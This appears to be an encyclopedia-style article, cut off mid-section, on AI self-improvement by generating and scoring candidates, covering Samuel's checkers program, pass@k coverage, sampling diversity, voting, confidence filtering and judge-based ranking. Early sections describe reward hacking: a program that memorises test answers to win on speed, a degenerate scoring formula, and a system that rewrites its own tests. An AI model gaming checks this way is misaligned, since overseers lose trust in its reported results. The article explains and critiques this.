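# Self-improvement by generating and selecting among internal candidates in AI systems

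## The basic loop and where it came from

In self-improvement by generating and selecting among internal candidates, an AI system produces several versions of something, such as an answer, a program, a set of instructions, or a copy of itself, then compares them and keeps the one that does best. Engineers use these methods to get better answers from a finished model, to write faster programs, and to make training data for the next model. The idea is older than the language models that now carry it out. A checkers program of the 1950s improved by playing an altered version of itself against the version it had kept.

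### Four steps

In the basic loop, the system produces competing variants (*candidates*), scores each one, selects among them by score, and keeps what it selected. The part of the system that produces candidates is the *generator*, and whatever supplies the scores is the *scorer*.

Suppose a programmer asks a language model (a program that produces text) for a function that sorts a list of numbers. The model writes eight versions. A test suite runs each version on a few hundred lists and eliminates five that get at least one list wrong. The other three take 0.42, 0.31 and 0.55 seconds to sort a million numbers. The system keeps the 0.31-second version and, in the next round, shows it to the model and asks for eight faster variants. If none of them both passes the tests and takes less than 0.31 seconds, the system keeps the old version. The kept program therefore never gets slower from one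 round to the next, apart from noise in the timing.

That guarantee covers only the measured time on those particular tests. If no test contains an empty list, a version that crashes on empty lists can win. A version that recognises the test lists and returns stored answers can also win, because it would be very fast. Researchers call this gaming the scorer, which means getting a high mark without doing the task the mark is supposed to measure. The loop can also stall because the generator cannot produce anything better, and careful marking does not help with that.

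A test suite and a clock are *external checks*, because their results do not depend on the model's own assessment. Many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no such check. A system that runs the loop on essays usually relies on a *judge*, a model (often the generator itself) that scores the candidates.

Candidates are "internal" if the system generates them itself. A service that forwards a question to three companies' models and picks the best reply is selecting among external candidates. The scorer, however, may be external. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) likewise define the "self" in self-improvement, in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, to allow separate verifiers, reward models or teacher models, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision.

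Almost anything a system can vary and score can be a candidate. Later sections cover answers, critiques, arguments in a debate, practice problems, programs, prompts, whole networks, and versions of an agent's own code. The scorer can be a candidate too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies 318 of them as work on improving the evaluator, which may be a judge, a marking scheme or a verifier.

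### Some machine-learning terms

A *language model* takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating, so answering the same question eight times can produce eight different programs. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

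The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing systems. An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Its *harness* is everything around the model that makes this possible, including the prompts, tools, memory and controlling code.

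### What remains after the loop has run

The eight sorting functions can lead to three rather different outcomes, and people use the word "self-improvement" for all of them.

In the simplest case, the programmer takes the fastest function and closes the session. The result is probably better than a single attempt would have been, but the model hasn't changed, so it is no more likely to write a good function if someone asks the same question tomorrow.

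Alternatively, the system saves something outside the weights, such as the function itself in a library for reuse, or a prompt that tends to produce faster functions. This leaves the model unchanged but gives the system around it a better artefact to work with. Saved artefacts are not always useful, though. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of "skills", which are written procedures that an agent loads when needed. Skills written by people raised the agents' pass rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models gave no measurable gain.

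Or the engineers fine-tune the model on the three programs that passed (in practice, many thousands). This changes the weights, so the model may write better sorting functions on the first try, and perhaps better functions of other kinds.

In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this division a notation. They write an agent at time t as A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t)), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, their word for the harness. The agent also has a temporary state X(t), such as intermediate plans and short-term working memory, which it typically discards when the task ends. A better output involves only X, a better artefact changes Σ, and a better model changes θ. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the scaffold are typically quicker and easier to undo, while changes to the weights take more computation and affect the model's behaviour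 globally. One in-between case is test-time training, in which a system adjusts the weights during use, and the adjustment may last only for a session.

The surveys disagree on which of these outcomes count as self-improvement. Chen and colleagues include any system that produces a better version "of itself or of its own outputs", so a best-of-eight answer qualifies. Ren and colleagues exclude it because they require a durable change to θ or Σ. Yang and colleagues require continuity, meaning that each round must build on the results of earlier ones. A claim that a system "improves itself" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what would persist after a restart.

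### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that could learn to play better checkers than its author. It could do this in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, given the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of board features. This scoring formula was the candidate. It always included the advantage in pieces. The program chose 16 other features from a list of 38 and set the size and sign of each coefficient.

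Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its scoring formula as it played. It compared its earlier score for a position with the score that look-ahead gave a move later, adjusted the coefficients according to the difference, and replaced features that seemed unimportant. Beta used one formula for the whole game. At the end, a neutral part of the program decided which player had won or was ahead. If Alpha did better, Beta adopted its formula. If Beta did better, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks (the usual setting) the program set the coefficient of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel wanted this drastic change because the search could get trapped on what he called secondary maxima, where every small change to the formula makes play worse even though a very different formula would be better.

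In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and the learning was erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest coefficient at some point. Samuel then made several changes, including adding a new feature every 32 moves instead of every eight. He also had Beta adopt Alpha's formula only after Alpha won a majority of games, because a single win might have been luck. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

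Samuel took this as a sign of greater stability, but he warned that the two series were not strictly comparable. Beta adopted Alpha's formula less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled adoption during some of the tests. A Beta that seldom updates is probably also easier to beat. Alpha's losses in the first series were also a poor guide to its strength. It lost five of its last seven games there, just as the program was approaching the level that people called "a better-than-average player", but Beta had been getting better too. A program's wins against its earlier self are enough to run the loop, but they are a poor measure of progress. Samuel also had the program play human opponents and compared its choices with the moves that checker masters recommended.

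In a footnote, Samuel describes what would now count as gaming the scorer. Alpha's learning rule pushed the score of the present position towards the score of the position some moves later. A formula that counted the squares on the board would satisfy that rule perfectly, since the number never changes, but would be useless for playing checkers. To prevent this, Samuel made the piece-advantage term compulsory and did not let the learning procedure alter it.

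### Pandemonium, genetic algorithms and after

Samuel's program had two complete players compete, whereas Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed a pattern recogniser whose own parts compete. He first presented it at a symposium in Teddington in 1958, and he took the name from *Paradise Lost*, as he recalled in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*. The design has four levels of "demons". Data demons store the input and pass it on, subdemons compute features of it, each cognitive demon weighs the evidence for one pattern, and a decision demon picks the pattern with the strongest evidence.

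Selfridge thought the chief advantage of this arrangement was its openness to "adaptive self-improvement". He reasoned that quasi-independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. In later accounts of Pandemonium, the machine improves by replacing subdemons that contribute little with variants of the useful ones. Unlike selecting whole players, selecting parts requires working out how much each part contributed to a result they all produced together.

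Grefenstette (1985), in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, credited John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) with formulating genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a *population* of candidates, typically strings of symbols. It scores each string and lets the better ones leave more copies in the next generation. New variants arise when two parents exchange pieces (crossover) or when a symbol changes at random (mutation). Samuel's program had only one challenger and one incumbent, so it needed a drastic change to get off a secondary maximum. A population can hold several dissimilar candidates at once, so the search can continue from others when one stops improving, but the algorithm has to score all of them.

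None of these procedures changed its own way of learning, so Ren and colleagues class Samuel's program as an advanced learning system rather than a "self-improving" one. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, went further by varying and testing its own problem-solving rules. But Ren and colleagues, following a criticism that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, point out that its success depended heavily on the user, who did much of the scoring by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules by hand. Schmidhuber's later answer was the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the change will help.

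### Does improvement follow the scorer?

The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues makes roughly this distinction in the modern work. *Bounded self-refinement* improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. *Open-ended recursive self-improvement* also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, with no fixed external reference. The sorting loop is bounded, but it would become open-ended if the system could rewrite the tests and decide for itself what "better" meant. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded loops.

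Chen and colleagues also rank scorers by reliability. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, then the results of running code, then learned judges, and last a model's own signals, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. Their central claim is that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the scorer is more reliable, which they call "a qualitative pattern" and not a measured law. As evidence, they cite systems such as Google's AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs under automatic scoring. They also note that almost every new self-critique method in their collection uses some outside signal.

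The claim is plausible, but the survey alone cannot establish it. The survey covers only a sample of papers, 74% of them from 2026, and one annotator classified them. It includes work inside the leading companies only to the extent that they publish it. The word "demonstrated" is also a problem, because a proof checker makes improvement easier to prove as well as easier to achieve. Strong results would therefore be concentrated at the top of the ranking even if loops on essays worked nearly as well but nobody could show it.

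In one experiment that Chen and colleagues treat as direct support, models went through ten rounds of self-critique with no outside information. The amount of informational change fell by 55% over the rounds; a single verification step at round three got the process moving again. This measure does not distinguish a loop that goes in circles from one that has settled on a good answer, because change would shrink in both cases.

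Other results in the survey suggest that a reliable scorer is not sufficient. In one study of reinforcement learning for code, the share of problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was a genuine pass-or-fail check. In a comparison of 34 ways of using extra computation on an answer, the best gain over ordinary step-by-step answering was 7.1 points, at roughly twenty times the compute. Some of the apparent benefit of a clever loop may therefore come from making more attempts. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to keep the generator, the tasks and the amount of compute fixed and change only the scorer.

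## How a model produces many different candidates

The simplest way to get many candidates from a language model is to give it the same prompt many times, which researchers call *repeated sampling*. How much this helps depends on how often the model solves the problem in a single attempt and how much its attempts differ.

### Coverage

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. It then fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one of the k candidates is correct is

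1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's *coverage* on a problem, also written pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.05, ten attempts include a success 40% of the time. Fifty attempts include one 92% of the time, because the chance that all fifty fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.077.

In practice nobody knows p, and researchers have to estimate coverage from a finite batch of samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. The experimenter generates n samples (at least k of them), counts the c correct ones, and computes

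1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the batch, without putting any back, are all wrong. Averaging the result over all problems gives the score for a benchmark.

For example, suppose one of ten samples is correct and k is 5. Half of all possible groups of five contain the correct sample, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the measured success rate of 0.1 into the first formula gives only 0.41, because that formula allows the same wrong sample to be drawn twice. Estimates made this way are too low on average, whereas the estimator above is unbiased.

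Neither method is much use for a problem that has no correct samples. The estimate is then zero for every k, but *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cautions that correct answers may be rare rather than impossible. A model with a success probability of p = 0.001 per attempt fails all of its first 100 attempts about 90% of the time.

### Why a benchmark rises slowly

On one problem, coverage approaches 100% quickly. On a benchmark that mixes easy and very hard problems, it doesn't. Imagine a benchmark with equal numbers of four kinds of problem:

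| Chance of success per attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 2% | 22% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 0.2% | 2% | 22% | 92% |
| Whole benchmark | 31% | 54% | 78% | 98% |

A single attempt solves 14% of this benchmark on average, and fifty attempts solve 54%. If every problem had a 14% chance of being solved on each attempt, fifty attempts would solve 99.9% of them. Each further tenfold increase in attempts adds only 20 to 24 points, because the easy problems are already solved and the extra attempts help only with the hard ones.

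Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Across all the problems together, the negative logarithm of coverage instead followed a power law, shrinking in proportion to k^(−b). This quantity is close to the average failure rate when coverage is high. They proved that, under mild conditions, the power law holds exactly when the density of problems with a success rate p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). A smaller b means more very hard problems, so extra attempts help less. Ten times as many attempts reduce the failures to a tenth if b is 1, but only to about half if b is 0.3.

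Some problems may have p = 0, and no number of attempts will solve those. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) includes them in its model of coverage, so predicted coverage levels off at the share of problems that the AI system can solve. Problems with p = 0 are hard to distinguish from problems with a tiny p in a short run. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts coverage at 10,000 attempts from dozens to hundreds of samples, using a rule that gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. But its tests could not resolve success rates below one in 10,000, and problems with such low rates are the ones that matter at larger budgets.

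### Measurements, from Pythia to GPT-5.4

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one fix passed for 56% of the bugs, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. In many of the experiments, the share of problems solved at least once rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. But the eight Pythia models solved none of the same programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

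Several attempts with a cheaper model can also solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a more expensive model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With the same amount of computation, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model had better coverage than the 70-billion-weight version on three benchmarks, but the larger model almost always did better on the competitive programming problems.

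The 56% isn't quite comparable with the 43% of a system that submits one fix, because it assumes that whoever chooses among the 250 fixes can run the benchmark's own tests. More attempts also mean more chances to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had unreliable tests, although removing those problems gave similar results. On MATH they marked only the final answer, which is often a small number, so lucky guesses may explain some of the tiny Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% with 10,000 attempts. They also checked by hand 105 solutions to school-level problems that reached the correct answer, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, but a much stronger Llama model had written those solutions.

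The gains from repetition look smaller with newer models and harder problems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight in the two runs combined, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten FrontierMath problems it had failed in every earlier run, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concludes from this and similar evidence that the share of problems solved in at least one run by any model of the time would probably level off below 70%.

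A better model can raise that limit. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the Tier 4 problems in a single run, including four that no model had solved before. All earlier models together had solved 13. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of Tier 4, the same share that the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro solved in one run. The ten-run figure counts a problem as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, while GPT-5.4 Pro had to give one answer per problem.

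### How alike the samples are

Given the same prompt and weights, a model's samples are statistically independent because each uses fresh random draws. But if the model misunderstands a term in the question, it will probably do so in most of the samples, and the fiftieth attempt will add very little. *ScaleDiag* (2026) measured such agreement on tasks where a model must point to the right place on a screen. Across four models and eight samples per task, only 23.1% of cases contained both right and wrong answers, and in the rest the samples were all right or all wrong.

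A model's candidates can be much the same even when a request is open-ended and may have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and gave detailed results for 25. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1.0. They compared responses by converting each to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meaning close together, and computing the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 responses was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

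That last comparison makes the narrowing look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a lot of vocabulary even if their ideas have nothing in common. Among the original study's responses, pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs compared in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some narrowing remains after the correction. Nobody yet knows how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

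Counting ideas directly still shows a rather uneven distribution. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Alternatives were rare, and many came from models that listed several metaphors. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied responses.

One plausible cause is *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It rewards the kinds of answer that people or automatic checks prefer, which concentrates probability on them. Reinforcement learning can reduce variety, but the Hivemind data come from finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of shared training text. Jiang and colleagues say the exact causes of the similarity between models are unclear.

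### Getting more variety

Raising the temperature can make responses more varied, but at high settings the text tends to become incoherent. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with *min-p sampling*, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that this is weak evidence against changing the sampling settings in general, because the human ratings published with min-p show no gain in diversity.

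Rewording the prompt increases variety more, at least on some measures. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the *effective rank* of a model's answers, roughly the number of directions in which their embeddings vary, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the labelling model could classify fewer answers, so the prompts may have produced stranger wording more reliably than new ideas.

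Another option is to ask for several distinct answers in one response, so that the model can see what it has already written. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TurboEvolve* while searching for better programs for a mathematical optimisation problem. They compared asking for a set of different programs in each call with making a separate call for each program, using the same context. After about 798 programs each, the average result was 4.85% better when the programs were requested in sets. This method also sent the shared context only once per set, so with equal token budgets it could test about four times as many programs. The comparison at equal program counts used only one problem and one model, Gemini-3-Flash.

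In another TurboEvolve experiment, on packing circles into a square, each call produced a set of seven programs. The first program improved on its parent in 9.1% of calls, and at least one of the seven did so in 32.7%. If the seven had been independent, each with a 9.1% chance of improving, at least one would have improved in 49% of calls. The actual rate may be lower because some calls are harder than others or because programs in a set tend to fail together.

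Mixing models should help if they have different weaknesses, but the evidence in these sources is not very encouraging. Jiang and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between responses from different models, and two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 problems, and adding every problem that any other model had ever solved brought the total to only 17. Most of those other models were weaker, so a mixture of equally strong models might gain more.

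### Models trained to branch

Repeated sampling runs the model many times without needing access to its internals. A few developers have instead trained models to explore several lines of reasoning within one response.

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *ParaThinker* that a single long chain of reasoning wastes tokens because the model rarely recovers from a bad start. To test this, they had a model continue from the openings of its own failed solutions, using up to 1,600 tokens of each. The model reached the right answer less often as these openings got longer.

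ParaThinker works in two stages. First, the model writes several reasoning paths at the same time. Each path begins with its own marker, which the model has learned to treat as a cue for a separate line of thought, and a mask prevents the model from using one path while writing another. All the paths stop when one of them finishes. In the second stage, the model reads the question and all the paths together and writes one final answer. It reuses the calculations stored during the first stage, so it doesn't have to process the paths again. Tokens in different paths can have the same position number, so a learned label on each path helps the model tell them apart.

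Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two models for this, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, on about 6,200 problems with six reasoning paths each. These are the average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One path, up to 16,000 tokens | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One path, up to 128,000 tokens | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Majority vote over eight paths, up to 16,000 tokens each | 60.4% | 76.4% |
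| ParaThinker with eight paths, up to 16,000 tokens each | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Eight paths clearly beat one path with the same total token limit. But ordinary sampling followed by a majority vote achieves most of that gain, and the learned merging step adds only 2.8 points for the small model and 0.6 for the larger one. Wen and colleagues report average advantages over voting of 4.3 and 2.0 points, but those averages include runs with two paths, where a vote can only settle a disagreement at random. The training data do not explain the remaining gain. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on the same solutions without branching, a vote over eight paths scored 59.7%.

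Merging could produce a program or an essay, whereas voting needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers. A merged answer could even be right when every path is wrong. These tests hardly explore this potential, and Wen and colleagues left tasks such as coding for future work. Their method is also fast, because most of the delay in generating text comes from moving the model's weights through memory, and several paths can share each transfer. In their hardware test, generating 16 paths took less than twice as long as generating one.

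Google has used parallel thinking in the Deep Think mode of its Gemini models. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model generates many ideas at once, considers them simultaneously, and may revise or combine them before answering. InfoQ's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Parallelizes Creative Problem-Solving*, citing Google, reports that reinforcement learning encouraged the model to use its longer reasoning time to test several hypotheses. A related version, which could spend hours on a problem, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The version for subscribers was faster but reasoned in somewhat less depth.

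Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits this parallel reasoning for the mode's score of 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that the score had reached 84.6% by February 2026, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from branching, because the comparison changes the model version as well as the thinking mode and doesn't hold computation equal.

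### Coverage is only a ceiling

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. A system that returns one of its candidates therefore can't have an accuracy higher than its coverage. With a proof checker or a good test suite, its accuracy can get close to that limit, but otherwise it may stay far below.

On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they selected answers by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The screen-pointing tasks in ScaleDiag gave a similar result with far fewer samples. Eight samples raised coverage 5.1 to 11.0 points above the accuracy of a single most-likely answer, but choosing the most central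 of the eight guesses changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. On the problems that were solved only with extra sampling, often just one or two of the eight guesses were right, so the most central guess was usually wrong.

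## How candidates are chosen when there is no answer key

A system without a test suite or a proof checker needs some other basis for choosing among its candidates, and five are common:

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Many final answers | Count identical answers | The most frequent answer | Many samples share one mistake |
| Model's own confidence | The same answers and the model's token probabilities | Drop uncertain attempts, then count weighted votes | The answer with the most weight | The model is confident and wrong |
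| Single marking | One candidate at a time | A judge marks it, for example as right or wrong | An accepted candidate | The judge accepts too many wrong ones |
| Pairwise comparison | Two candidates at a time | A judge picks the better one, and a formula turns the results into a ranking | The top-ranked candidate | The judge can't tell good from bad |
| Reward model | A request and one candidate | A separately trained network computes a score | The highest-scoring candidate | The winner is one that the network overrates |

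### Majority vote

In a majority vote, also called self-consistency, the system samples many answers, groups the identical ones and returns the answer from the largest group. Only the final answers have to match, so two attempts that reach 42 through different reasoning count as votes for the same answer. Some systems then train on the winning answers.

The correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. If a model gives it in 40% of samples and the other 60% are split evenly among a dozen wrong answers, the correct answer almost always wins a vote over 100 samples. But if 45% of samples give the same wrong answer and the remaining 15% scatter, a vote over 100 samples is right only about 29% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 about 4%, even though a single sample is still right 40% of the time. More samples make the vote more likely to select the model's most probable answer, even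 when that answer is wrong. This is probably why voting accuracy on MATH hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 samples while coverage kept rising.

### The model's own confidence

An ordinary vote ignores how sure the model was. DeepConf, a method from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. At each position it takes the k most likely tokens and calculates

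C = −(1/k) × (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ)

A high C means high confidence because, when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, the other k − 1 tokens have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers.

An average over a whole solution can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. DeepConf therefore averages the confidence score C over overlapping windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens and rates each solution by its lowest-scoring windows. Another version uses only the last 2,048 tokens. The system then keeps the 10% or 90% of solutions with the highest confidence and weights each one's vote by its confidence.

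The best-known result is for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A single attempt was right 91.8% of the time, and a majority vote over 512 attempts was right 97.0% of the time. Restricting the vote to the 10% of those attempts with the most confident endings raised this to 99.9%. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the 2.9-point gain is about one problem. The 99.9% was also the best score among several versions that Fu and colleagues tried, and the others scored between 96.9% and 98.1%.

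Filtering could help much more on harder problems. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same rule raised the accuracy of a smaller model, DeepSeek-8B, from 69.6% to 83.9%. But it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, and Fu and colleagues blame such losses on overconfidence in wrong answers. Keeping 90% of the attempts is safer but usually changes little. Weighting each attempt's vote by its average confidence, without discarding any, changed no reported result by more than 0.4 points compared with an ordinary vote.

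A system can also save computation by using confidence to abandon attempts before they finish. One version of DeepConf finishes 16 attempts to set a confidence threshold, stops any later attempt whose confidence falls below it, and ends the vote once one answer holds 95% of the weight. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this version used 84.7% fewer tokens than the full vote and scored 97.9%, compared with 99.9% for the version that finishes all 512 attempts.

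### A judge that marks one candidate at a time

A judge can evaluate essays and programs, which can't be tallied in a vote. But when correct candidates are rare, most of the ones it accepts can be wrong. Suppose that 5% of candidates are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 32% of the 140 accepted candidates are correct. Generating a million candidates would give the same percentage, because the numbers of correct and wrong acceptances would grow in proportion.

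If p is the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong ones that it accepts, then the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The judge's acceptance multiplies a candidate's odds of being correct by t/f, which here raises them from 1:19 to 9:19. On an easier problem where half the candidates are correct, about 90% of those the same judge accepts would be correct. To do as well on the hard problem, it would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong candidates.

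*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines *verifier gain* as the judge's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the generator's own accuracy. This is how much accuracy would improve if a system kept sampling until the judge accepted an answer, with no limit on attempts. In the example the gain is 27 points, so the judge is very useful even though most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

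Requiring two approvals would raise the share of accepted candidates that are correct from 32% to 81% if the judge's errors were independent. But a judge that misses a mistake once will probably miss it again, so the gain is likely to be smaller. The system could also pick the most common answer among the accepted candidates, which works if the wrong answers differ from each other.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

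Language models are often too generous when they mark candidates one at a time. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that they recognise most correct programs but also approve many wrong ones. In a test on 500 pairs of competition programs, marking each program separately was 59% accurate, while comparing the two directly was 86% accurate. A comparison requires no fixed standard of what is good enough, since the judge only has to pick the program more likely to pass.

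The system then has to combine many comparisons, some of which will contradict each other. The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate i a strength s(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Two equally strong candidates each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A candidate whose strength is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose strength is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The system estimates the strengths that make the observed results most likely. These estimates account for the strength of each candidate's opponents, so a candidate that wins two of its four comparisons against strong candidates can rank above one that wins two of four against weak candidates.

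OpenDeepThink combines this ranking with revision, using the same model to write and judge programs. In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 20 programs for each problem and compared each with four others chosen at random. The system discarded the bottom quarter and had the model rewrite the rest in response to criticisms from the comparisons. It also kept unchanged copies of the top quarter. After three rounds, it compared each program with ten others and submitted the winner. Each problem took about 285 model calls but only roughly 27 minutes, because most of the calls could run at the same time.

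| | All 192 problems | 64 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 61% | 11% |
| Top-ranked of the first 20 programs | 72% | 23% |
| Top-ranked program after three rounds | 83% | 50% |
| At least one of the first 20 correct | 83% | 50% |

Ranking the first 20 programs closed half of the gap to their coverage on the full set, but less than a third on the hardest problems. The rest of the improvement came from later rounds, which produced better programs. On the 73 problems from the competition site Codeforces, the full process raised the estimated rating from 2851 to 3256 (uncertainty range 3049 to 3655). When a model's first batch contained no solution to a problem, later rounds rarely found one.

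It is less clear how much of the gain comes from comparing programs in pairs. When a judge marked each of the first 20 programs 14 times, the program with the highest marks was right on 26% of the hardest problems, slightly more than the 23% from the first pairwise ranking. But the marking took 280 marks, while the ranking took only 40 comparisons. In a closer test, the model revised its programs six times and marked each one eight times, using 300 calls. This reached 41%, compared with 50% for OpenDeepThink. Some of that nine-point difference may come from better candidates, although Zhou and colleagues attribute all of it to selection. A random program from OpenDeepThink's final set was right 36% of the time, compared with 33% for one from the other method's final set.

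The method did worse outside programming. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the top-ranked answer was right 58.5% of the time at first and 54.3% after two rounds. A majority vote over the same candidates improved by 3.1 points. Results rose in mathematics, biology and physics and fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that repeated selection amplifies noise where the judge can't recognise a correct answer. That is plausible, but the fall in the humanities and social sciences amounts to two questions out of eight. (Some systems run similar tournaments between research ideas, which the section on debate describes.)

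### Reward models and best-of-N

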